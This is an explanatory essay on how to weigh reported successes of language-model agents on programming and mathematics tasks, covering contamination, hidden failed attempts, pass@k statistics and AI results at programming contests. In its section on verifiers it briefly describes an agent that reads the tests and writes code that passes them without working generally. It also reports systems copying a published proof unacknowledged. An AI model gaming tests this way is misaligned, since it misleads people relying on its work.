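# Can language models solve new programming and algorithmic problems? How to weigh reported successes

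## What counts as a new task and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since 2025, companies, programmers and mathematicians have reported that these models can do long technical tasks, such as translating large programs, writing a compiler, reproducing the results of research papers and settling open problems in mathematics. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five recent models one attempt at each of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. The best model settled two, and the other four settled none.

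Both findings can be right. Sumner's account shows that something happened once, with an experienced engineer supervising. Adamczewski and Bloom measured how often something else happens without help. Before drawing a conclusion about general ability from either one, a reader has to know what sort of system did the work, how new the task was, and how any unreported attempts turned out.

### Agents and scaffolds

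A language model only produces text. To work on a computer, it needs a second program around it, which researchers call a scaffold or a harness, and the two together make up an agent. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes how an agent works in a loop. The model receives its context, a text containing the task and a record of what has happened so far, and writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a test or search the literature, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal or a limit on time or money.

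The scaffold controls what goes into the context. This matters a lot on long jobs, because the record soon outgrows what a model can read at once. A scaffold can shorten the record, keep notes in files, or divide the work among several copies of the model. Rethlas, a scaffold that Liu describes, has a fresh copy of the model check each finished proof without seeing the reasoning behind it, because self-checking reduces errors only a little.

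The reported benefit of scaffolds varies. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, found in October 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra answered 7 of 10 problems correctly for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses Astra as its base, answered 9 for $1,888. The scaffold alone may not explain the higher score, since First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists models from Anthropic and Google among those that ProofCouncil calls. Adamczewski and Bloom note that on an earlier set of open conjectures, neither a more elaborate scaffold nor an offline library of papers improved on a minimal set-up. A result therefore applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold. It also depends on elicitation, the effort people put into getting a model's best performance, and a poor score sometimes means only that they put in little effort.

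### Four grades of novelty

Whether a task is new depends on what the model's training data contained. Contamination means that this data included the task's solution or a close variant of it. How much contamination weakens a reported success as evidence depends on the kind of novelty claimed.

The mildest kind of new task is a new instance of a familiar one, such as a fresh problem in a programming or mathematics contest. Liu compares contests to chess because the range of topics is set beforehand, a solution always exists, and a model can train on a big archive of earlier contests. A familiar method will usually solve the new problem. Organisers can use problems written after the model's training data ends, so that it hasn't seen the exact solution, but they can't stop it from training on the archive, which human contestants also study.

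Some tasks involve rebuilding a known program in another form, such as translating Bun or writing a new C compiler. Contamination can't be ruled out in these tasks, because a model translating a program is given the original, and open-source C compilers have been on the web for decades. Success is good evidence that an agent can turn a large design into working code, but weak evidence that it could have come up with the design.

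A third possibility is a problem that someone has solved but never published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten of these from working mathematicians. Each had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and the contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless the provider kept no data. Because a proof exists, the problem is solvable and its difficulty is roughly known. A similar published problem can still give the answer away. The organisers dropped two candidates for this reason after preliminary tests, but one of the final ten still closely resembled a problem that its contributor had already solved in print. Three of the four systems tested solved it, all by carrying over the earlier proof, and some of them reused the contributor's terminology and letter labels without acknowledging the source.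 On another problem, about randomly driven differential equations, one system found a correct proof using a different approach from the human one, and the approach impressed the referees.

That leaves problems listed as open. A model may still be able to copy a solution to one of these, because "open" often means only that the person keeping the list knows of no solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of these problems, did not know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it. The following month Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025),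 listed ten Erdős problems and described them more accurately, as problems for which the work had located previously published solutions. Liu mentions a later case, Erdős problem 397, for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof. It turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, dropped one of its problems on re-review because the answer was already in the literature.

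Most of the interesting cases fall between copying a solution and inventing a method. Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a spectrum. At one end the model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it applies or recombines known techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research, since mathematicians solve many problems this way. They add that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell such an adjustment from a new idea. Recombination is no reason to discount a result, but it limits what the result can support, because an agent that is good at adapting proofs from similar problems may be unable to solve a problem unlike any solved before.

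A problem's novelty is also separate from its difficulty. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten, and the solutions modified well-known techniques in straightforward ways. Some unpublished problems with eight-page proofs are much harder. In the second First Proof batch, no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry, and one system's claimed solution cited a theorem that does not exist.

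### Case reports, benchmarks and controlled trials

A case report, or anecdote, describes one or a few attempts that someone chose to report after the outcome was known. Even an accurate case report can mislead because successes are more likely than failures to become public, which is a selection effect. The report leaves out the denominator, the number of attempts or problems from which the successes came. Case reports can look a lot like experiments. For example, Liu tabulates problems that a model failed to solve alone but solved inside a scaffold, in one case within 44 minutes. However, Liu helped develop the scaffolds and selected the examples.

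A benchmark fixes its tasks in advance and scores every attempt by the same rule. First Proof began less formally and became a benchmark within four months. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. They didn't grade the answers or check how much people had helped the systems. For the second batch, they ran all the systems themselves, with no human input after the start, and sent the anonymous answers to expert referees. Strictly speaking, a benchmark gives a success rate only for its own tasks, and ten problems are a small sample.

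A controlled trial instead measures what difference AI makes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 software developers complete 246 tasks and decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Because of this, the developers could not save the AI for jobs that suited it, so a difference in working time beyond what chance would produce must come from the tools.

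All three kinds of evidence depend on a verifier, which is whatever decides that an answer is right. For programs it is usually a test suite. A suite checks only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and an agent that can read the tests may write code that passes them but works for little else. Careful evaluations therefore use held-out tests, which the model cannot see while it works. For other tasks, the verifier can be a scoring program that measures how good a construction is or checks that it has the required properties. A reliable scoring program can be hard to write. Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were withdrawn from another benchmark of open problems in July 2026 because its checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

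Expert referees or a proof checker can check a proof. Referees can also judge originality and exposition, but they are expensive and sometimes disagree. Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof is valid. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not show that the formal statement matches the intended question or that the result is new. It cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that confirmed 398 defects, including theorems that were vacuous as written.

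### Tao's template

People who argue about whether "AI can do research mathematics" are often arguing about different claims. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay that grew out of a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) rewrites the sentence as a template: at some point soon, some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each way of replacing every "some" with specifics gives a separate conjecture with its own truth value.

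The same template works for programming. Leaving the date aside, here is one weak and one strong way of completing it.

| Blank | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | One agent, perhaps not on sale | Any leading agent on general sale |
| Cost | Whatever a company will pay | Less than a programmer's pay for the same job |
| Supervision | An expert who watches and corrects throughout | None after the first instruction |
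| Task | Translating a program that has a thorough test suite | Most jobs that a professional team takes on, including original designs |
| Field | One software project | All kinds of software |
| Success rate | At least once | Nine attempts in ten |
| Quality | Passes the existing tests | Passes held-out tests, and other programmers can maintain it |

One honest case report is enough to establish the weak version, and no number of failures elsewhere would refute it. The strong version makes a claim about a rate over a wide range of tasks, so case reports can't establish it, however many there are. Only a representative sample with a known denominator can measure that rate. Most versions that matter to an employer or a research institute lie somewhere in between, and the evidence has to match the specific conditions each one states. For example, the 3% that Adamczewski and Bloom measured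 holds for one named model with a budget of $300 per attempt and no human help, on hard conjectures that required a proof in Lean. The figure may be different if any of these conditions changes.

### Five gaps in the reported evidence

Tao complains that most of the public evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions and leaves out much of what a reader would need to fill in the template. Adamczewski and Bloom divide this complaint into four gaps, on failures, costs, human guidance and contamination, and add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models.

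The most obvious thing a report can leave out is failures. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems and disclosed that its model had worked on about 4,000, a rate of roughly 9%. Readers who knew only about the 372 could not have calculated that rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, contrast the 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also note that OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which gives a full-solution rate of about 6%. Benchmark results can omit failures too. Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which many evaluations of agents had left out runs that failed, crashed or never started, and in which counting those runs differently changed the scores materially.

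The resources behind a result include both computing and the number of attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, written as pass@k, can only rise as k grows, so a success on the first try supports a different claim from a success on the hundredth. The amount of computing also varies widely. In First Proof's second batch, putting all ten problems directly to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117, while a scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles, using the same model cost $4,799. Jiang and colleagues cite an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow that took about 10,000 agents working at once and 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output.

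Human guidance covers more than prompting. Jiang and colleagues want reports to state who chose the problem, supplied definitions, picked among lines of attack, corrected mistakes and searched for earlier work. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that some of its answers to the first batch of First Proof problems were the best of a few attempts, as judged by people, and that staff had arranged an exchange between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style. It called the process a "fast sprint" that fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. The number of correct answers therefore cannot serve as a success rate for the model working alone.

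Contamination is the only one of the five gaps that a strict testing procedure does not close. It has to be addressed through the choice of problems, which is why Adamczewski and Bloom chose open ones. Once a solution becomes public, it may end up in the training data of later models, and the problem can then no longer be used to test them.

A case report usually features one model, often the publishing company's newest. Without a comparison across models, readers can't tell when an ability first appeared or whether a cheaper model would have done as well. First Proof's third batch allows such a comparison because different systems attempted the same ten problems. GPT-6 Astra produced seven correct answers for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every answer.

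## How much one reported success can show

Suppose a company announces that its agent has solved a problem that no machine had solved before, and independent experts confirm the solution. That one success refutes any claim that such agents cannot solve the problem. Like an existence proof in mathematics, it shows that there is at least one problem of this kind that the agent can solve, but not how many there are.

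If an engineer supplied the decisive idea, the success shows only that the agent can solve the problem with that help. For some purposes, one success is enough. A correct proof of a theorem, for example, is as useful if it took a thousand attempts as if it took one. But an employer deciding whether to give the agent next week's work needs to know how often it succeeds, and a single success may be strong evidence of that or almost none.

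### What hidden attempts do to the evidence

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and N the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

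A weak agent that succeeds in one of every hundred attempts on average has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of failing 300 times in a row. Its owner therefore has about a 95% chance of having at least one success to announce after 300 attempts.

Bayes' rule shows how much such an announcement should change a reader's beliefs. The reader multiplies the old odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first to its probability under the second. Suppose a reader thinks the agent's success rate is either 1% or 50%, with equal probability. The company promises to make one attempt and report the result either way, and the attempt succeeds. A success is 50 times as probable at a 50% rate as at a 1% rate, so the odds in favor of the higher rate move from 1:1 to 50:1, and its probability rises to 98%.

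Now suppose the company made 300 attempts and announced a success without mentioning the others. An agent with a 50% success rate was practically certain to succeed at least once, but an agent with a 1% rate also had a 95% chance. The odds in favor of the higher rate therefore rise only to about 1.05:1, a probability of 51%.

| Attempts behind the announcement | Chance of a success if p = 1% | Chance of a success if p = 50% | Probability that p = 50%, after the announcement |
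|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 61% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% | 51% |

A more sceptical reader, who starts by giving the higher rate a 10% chance, would raise that chance to 85% after the single promised attempt but leave it at about 10% after the announcement from 300 attempts.

Readers usually don't know N, the number of attempts. If one attempt and 300 attempts seem equally plausible, the probability that the agent has the higher success rate is 61%, much closer to the figure for 300 attempts than to the figure for one. The mere possibility of many unreported attempts accounts for most of the loss in confidence, because even a weak agent can easily produce a success to report if it has enough attempts.

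The same problem arises when the attempts are spread across many people instead of made by one company. If 300 programmers each try the agent once and only the one who succeeds writes about it, readers don't learn of the 299 failures. Reporting the total number of attempts fixes this. An agent with a 50% success rate would succeed about 150 times in 300, so a report of one success in 300 attempts rules out that rate.

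### The file drawer

Scientists knew about this distortion long before language models. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, described the extreme case. Many researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one like it at most 5% of the time. If 100 laboratories test a treatment that does nothing, about five of them will get a significant result by luck. If journals publish those five studies and the other 95 stay in file drawers, every published study will support a useless treatment. Rosenthal could not see the unpublished studies, but proposed calculating how many null results among them it would take to overturn a published conclusion.

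Many negative results seem to go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may come from researchers choosing the format for riskier hypotheses, but the gap is very large.

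The comparison with AI is limited because the published findings in Rosenthal's extreme case are false, while a program that passes thorough held-out tests works no matter how many failed programs came before it. With a good verifier, selective reporting distorts only the success rate that readers infer.

Rosenthal's calculation still applies. An agent with a 1% success rate needs 69 attempts before at least one success becomes more likely than not, so a reader can ask whether the people reporting the success could have afforded that many. Repeated attempts cost almost nothing when the task is a question typed into a chat window. When a job takes weeks and thousands of dollars, a long series of unreported full-scale attempts is much less plausible, though other people's failures at similar jobs may still be unreported.

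### At least one success, or success every time

Researchers who record every attempt can measure success rates directly, but they have to choose which rate to measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service, introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the same agent scores 83% on pass@k and 0.24% on pass^k.

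In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator makes n attempts, counts c successes, and may be tempted to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this shortcut is biased and used a different estimator:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%. The shortcut gives 67%. Over many such experiments with a true p of 0.3, the shortcut would average 76%, while the estimator would average the correct 83%. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of sets that contain only successes.

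Both estimators require that one attempt does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the agent's environment unchanged. If an agent finds notes or half-finished files from an earlier attempt, the two attempts are not independent.

Another mistake is to put a benchmark's average score into the simple formulas. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that a success probability belongs to a particular agent on a particular task. In their example, three quarters of an agent's work is a task on which it succeeds 20% of the time, and the rest is a task on which it succeeds 80% of the time, so its average is 35%. With k = 5, putting 0.35 into the formulas gives an 88% chance of at least one success and a 0.5% chance of five out of five. Calculating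 each task separately and then averaging gives 75% and 8%. Retries help less than the first calculation implies because most of them go to the hard task, while five successes in a row are more likely because the agent usually succeeds on the easy one.

Real agents show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 software bugs. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, fixed 34.4% of the bugs on an average attempt. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts was 52.9%, compared with 88% under the formula, and its chance of five successes was 15.5%, compared with 0.5%. Scores on the full benchmark also varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings, so a lead of two or three points from a single run may be luck.

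Newer models can be inconsistent too. On 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks and all three times on 31%. On another group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two figures were equal, so it must have either succeeded all three times or failed all three times on each task. Its second and third attempts solved no additional tasks.

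### Why a cheap verifier makes a low rate useful

The right measure depends on how much a failure matters. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. An agent with a 75% success rate completes three jobs in a row only 42% of the time. For ordinary programming, the most relevant figure is often pass@1, the chance of success on the first try, because a programmer doesn't want to read through five attempts.

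A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out an attempt that worked. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the selection method with Codex-S, an early programming model, on 164 short exercises. A single attempt solved 37.7% of them. When the model made 100 attempts at each exercise and the researchers used the exercise's own tests to select one, the figure rose to 77.5%. When they instead selected the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, the figure was only 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on having the tests.

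Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 1% of the time. If a test suite checks each attempt for free, a success costs $200 on average. If an expert has to spend $100 reading each attempt, a success costs $10,200 on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the general point that the cost per success has to include failed attempts and the effort of reviewing them. A success rate as low as the 3% that Adamczewski and Bloom measured on open conjectures can therefore be valuable when a computer checks the proofs.

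The verifier also has to be accurate. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. If an agent is right half the time, only about 1% of the accepted programs are wrong, but if it is right 1% of the time, about half of them are, because it writes far more wrong programs than correct ones. Lean hardly ever accepts an invalid proof, so it remains useful even at very low success rates.

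### No successes at all

An agent that fails all n of its attempts may still have a success rate above zero, but a high rate would have made that many failures unlikely. If the agent's success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. When n is large, this chance is 5% if p is about 3/n, so statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. They call this the rule of three. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, by the same arithmetic that gave the weak agent a 95% chance of at least one success. After ten failures the exact limit is 26%.

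Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and advised using it when there are more than 30 cases. The rule assumes a single unchanging rate, so ten failures on each of 30 different problems are weaker evidence about any one problem than 300 failures on that problem.

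Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule ignores what people already knew, which matters most when there are no successes to learn from. In their example, none of 167 patients given a new contrast agent for X-rays has a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of serious reactions. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and including that knowledge lowered the limit to 0.11%.

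How to interpret an AI agent's repeated failures depends on what is already known about the task. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the most likely explanation is a broken task, such as a test that looks for a file in a place the instructions never mentioned. That is sensible for routine programming, where such models usually succeed, but most people would expect a hundred failures on a famous open conjecture.

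### Why failure is weak evidence of inability

Even 300 failures set an upper limit on success only for the set-up that produced them. An agent may fail every time because its prompt is ambiguous, its budget runs out, or its computer lacks a necessary program. With the fault fixed, the same model may succeed on most attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about a test configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited that ability. It cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which better elicitation mattered much more on some agent tasks than a newer version of the model.

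A small token budget alone can hide what a model is able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at one million would have recorded all of these as failures. Hardware can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of six percentage points on one programming benchmark between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a single simple scaffold, so it treats its scores as a lower bound on what models could achieve with more effort.

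The writer Gwern Branwen made this point in July 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Branwen's essay *GPT 3* attributes many apparent failures to poor prompts, too few examples or bad settings for the random choice of words. In one case, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected questions that the model got wrong when asked through AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half. Some of that improvement may have been luck, since a model will sometimes do better on a second try at questions chosen because it failed them. But if luck can change the result, a single failure is weak evidence that the model can't answer a question.

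The second half of the maxim is logically right about any claim that no prompt, tool or budget would work, because nobody can try them all, but it is wrong about a fixed set-up. If an agent fails ten times in a row under the conditions in which a company plans to use it, the company can dismiss the idea that it succeeds half the time there, since an agent that did would have only about a one in a thousand chance of failing all ten. Repeated failure across many serious set-ups is also some evidence that a model can't do a task. Branwen is willing to consider that conclusion after ruling out the usual faults, and the essay describes one failure that poor sampling would not explain. On a task that required telling odd from even, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probabilities, however many examples the prompt contained.

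A right answer proves knowledge only if the model couldn't easily have produced it some other way. In 2020, people showed that GPT-3 could be prompted to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real", as if it could tell sense from nonsense. Davis tried a similar prompt on a list of questions and published every result. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. The successes in the original demonstration were real, but they were weak evidence that GPT-3 could tell the difference. A long program that passes demanding held-out tests is much harder to produce by luck, though the model may still have copied it.

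## Programming contests with problems nobody has seen

Copying is hard in a programming contest, because the organisers write the problems for the event and keep them secret until it starts. The format also avoids other weaknesses of a typical case report. The number of problems is fixed, so anyone can see how many a contestant failed to solve. The organisers run every submitted program on hidden tests, with limits on its running time and memory. People attempt the same problems with the same time limit, and their results show how hard the problems were.

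These contests don't control for everything. An AI system may use far more computing power than any person has, and it may write hundreds of programs before it submits one. Its owner may also not report a bad result.

### The 2025 finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students. At its World Finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems. A program counted only if it passed every hidden test. Teams that solved the same number of problems were ranked by time, with 20 minutes added for each wrong submission to a problem that the team later solved. The best team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, according to CPHOF, an archive of contest results.

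OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, OpenAI said the system entered an official on-site AI track with the same problems, time limit and judging as the students. Its first submission was right on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. A longer extract in Willison (2025) describes a group of general-purpose models, none of them trained specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The submission counts don't show how many programs the models wrote and rejected, or how much computing that took.

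Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it competed remotely and solved eight of them within 45 minutes. Its total time would have placed it second among the university teams. Several agents each proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and revised their programs based on all the attempts. Lin and Cheng don't say how many agents or attempts there were. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted programs were correct, but it did not check the system or how Google ran it.

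The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, has more lenient rules. Each of its six problems is worth 100 points, and a program that handles only the easier cases earns some of them. In 2025 contestants could make up to 50 submissions per problem. An OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, the company's system had placed in the 49th percentile.

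A human won the third big contest of 2025, the heuristic division of the World Tour Finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser. Contestants in this division spend hours raising their score on an optimisation problem, while those in the algorithm division write programs that must compute exact answers. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% after ten hours, as Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* reports. The model came second, ahead of the other 11 human finalists. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

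### A problem that no university team solved

In Problem C at the 2025 ICPC finals, a network of ducts carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the program has to find the settings that fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. If the reservoirs are equally large, this means making the smallest inflow as large as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so a program can't try them all.

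Gemini's solution, as Lin and Cheng describe it, gives each reservoir a priority value that sets how much the program favours it. With the priorities fixed, the program only has to maximise the weighted total of the inflows. It can start at the reservoirs and work backwards, calculating what a litre of liquid is worth at each junction and sending everything down the most valuable duct. This method of building an answer from the answers to smaller parts is called dynamic programming.

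The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, connects this easier question to the original one. If the priorities add up to 1, the largest weighted total can't be lower than the best possible smallest inflow. The two are equal for the least favourable priorities, so the program has to find the priorities that make the largest weighted total as low as possible.

For example, suppose one litre per second enters a network with two ducts. One leads to reservoir A, and the other leads to reservoir B but leaks half of what it carries. If a share x goes towards A, the inflows are x and (1 − x)/2. The smaller inflow is largest when the two are equal, at x = 1/3, where both are 1/3. Now suppose A has priority w and B has priority 1 − w, and the score is the sum of the inflows weighted by priority. Sending all the water down one duct gives the best score, which is w or (1 − w)/2, whichever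 is larger. That best score is lowest at w = 1/3, where it is also 1/3.

The score forms a bowl when plotted against the priorities. Gemini's program finds the lowest point by ternary search, which compares the score at two points, discards the part of the range that can't contain it, and repeats. Because there are several priorities to set, the program runs one search inside another.

Gemini solved the problem within half an hour, while none of the 139 university teams solved it in five hours. Lin and Cheng explain the idea that worked but not the failed attempts before it, so nobody outside Google can tell how often the system would find that idea.

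### The 2026 contests

OpenAI won both AtCoder divisions in 2026. The organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to suit humans, but Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and no human finalist solved problem C or E.

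Spectators could follow the system's failures as they happened. The Decoder reports that after two hours it had made several unsuccessful attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev works on reasoning models at OpenAI, which sponsored the event. He said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything in under an hour. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, without internet access, running in a small scaffold that lets it use more computing.

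A team at the chip company NVIDIA ran its own system on the problems from the August 2026 IOI before they became public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

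Ficek and colleagues disclose much more about their method than OpenAI or Google did. They took NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra model and trained it further on another model's solutions to old contest problems. During the contest, the model wrote 200 programs per problem in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth. After each round, the system submitted ten of them and used the scores to guide the next. In total, it wrote about 1,800 programs per problem and submitted 50, the most the rules allowed. At its peak, the run used 760 of NVIDIA's processors.

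A single run can score well by luck, so the team later ran a simpler version of the procedure five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. All five were far above the gold-medal line, though the lowest was just below the best human score.

The 2026 ICPC finals have not happened yet. The ICPC lists them for April 2027 in Dubai, so the 2025 results remain its latest.

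### How often a single program is right

A contest score for a system that writes 1,800 programs is weak evidence of how often one of them works. Ficek and colleagues measured this by scoring single programs from ten models, with no selection or feedback. They used the 2025 ICPC and IOI problems and *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of problems from the ICPC, the IOI and the contest site Codeforces. Its makers keep updating it to make contamination less likely. Here are the results for six of the models. "CC" marks the versions with extra contest training.

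| Model | ICPC 2025, problems solved | LiveCodeBench Pro, problems solved | IOI 2025, share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.7% | 83.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.6% | 78.2% | 56.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 57.4% | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 51.0% | 71.6% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 42.0% | 45.6% | 37.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 16.9% | 17.6% | 21.7% |

On the IOI problems, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 304 points on average with one program per problem and 502 with the five-round procedure. The 2025 gold-medal line was 438.3, so the model passed it with repeated attempts and feedback but not with a single program per problem. The 2025 problems had been public for about a year by the time of these tests. NVIDIA removed them from the contest training it added, but the model may have seen them earlier, so some of these scores may be too high.

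Success also falls steeply as problems get harder, which averages don't show. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the small model of that name, using tools, solved 89.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the second quarter of 2025, 36.8% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. With many attempts, the same model solved ten of the 12 ICPC problems, twice as many as expected from its 42% success rate with a single program.

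The strongest models of early 2025 had a similar profile. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* appeared, the best of them solved 53% of medium problems and no hard ones on the first try, without tools. Olympiad medallists who reviewed the failed programs found that models did well when the main difficulty was writing the code, and badly when a problem needed subtle reasoning or had many special cases. AtCoder's algorithm problems are of the second type. Dębiak describes them as requiring a lot of thought but relatively little code, so OpenAI's five out of five in 2026 is good evidence that this weakness has shrunk, though five problems are too few to establish a new success rate.

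Newer tests that report results by problem type do not always use new problems. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) uses 15 problems for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels, but all 315 come from the training portion of an old public collection, so a model may have memorized the answers.

The best current test of leading models on fresh problems is Vals AI's *IOI* (October 2026). Vals AI, an independent tester, gave 46 models the 18 problems from three years of the IOI, including the 2026 problems, which came out after the models' training. The models could write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't submit a program to see its score. Vals AI graded only the final program for each problem.

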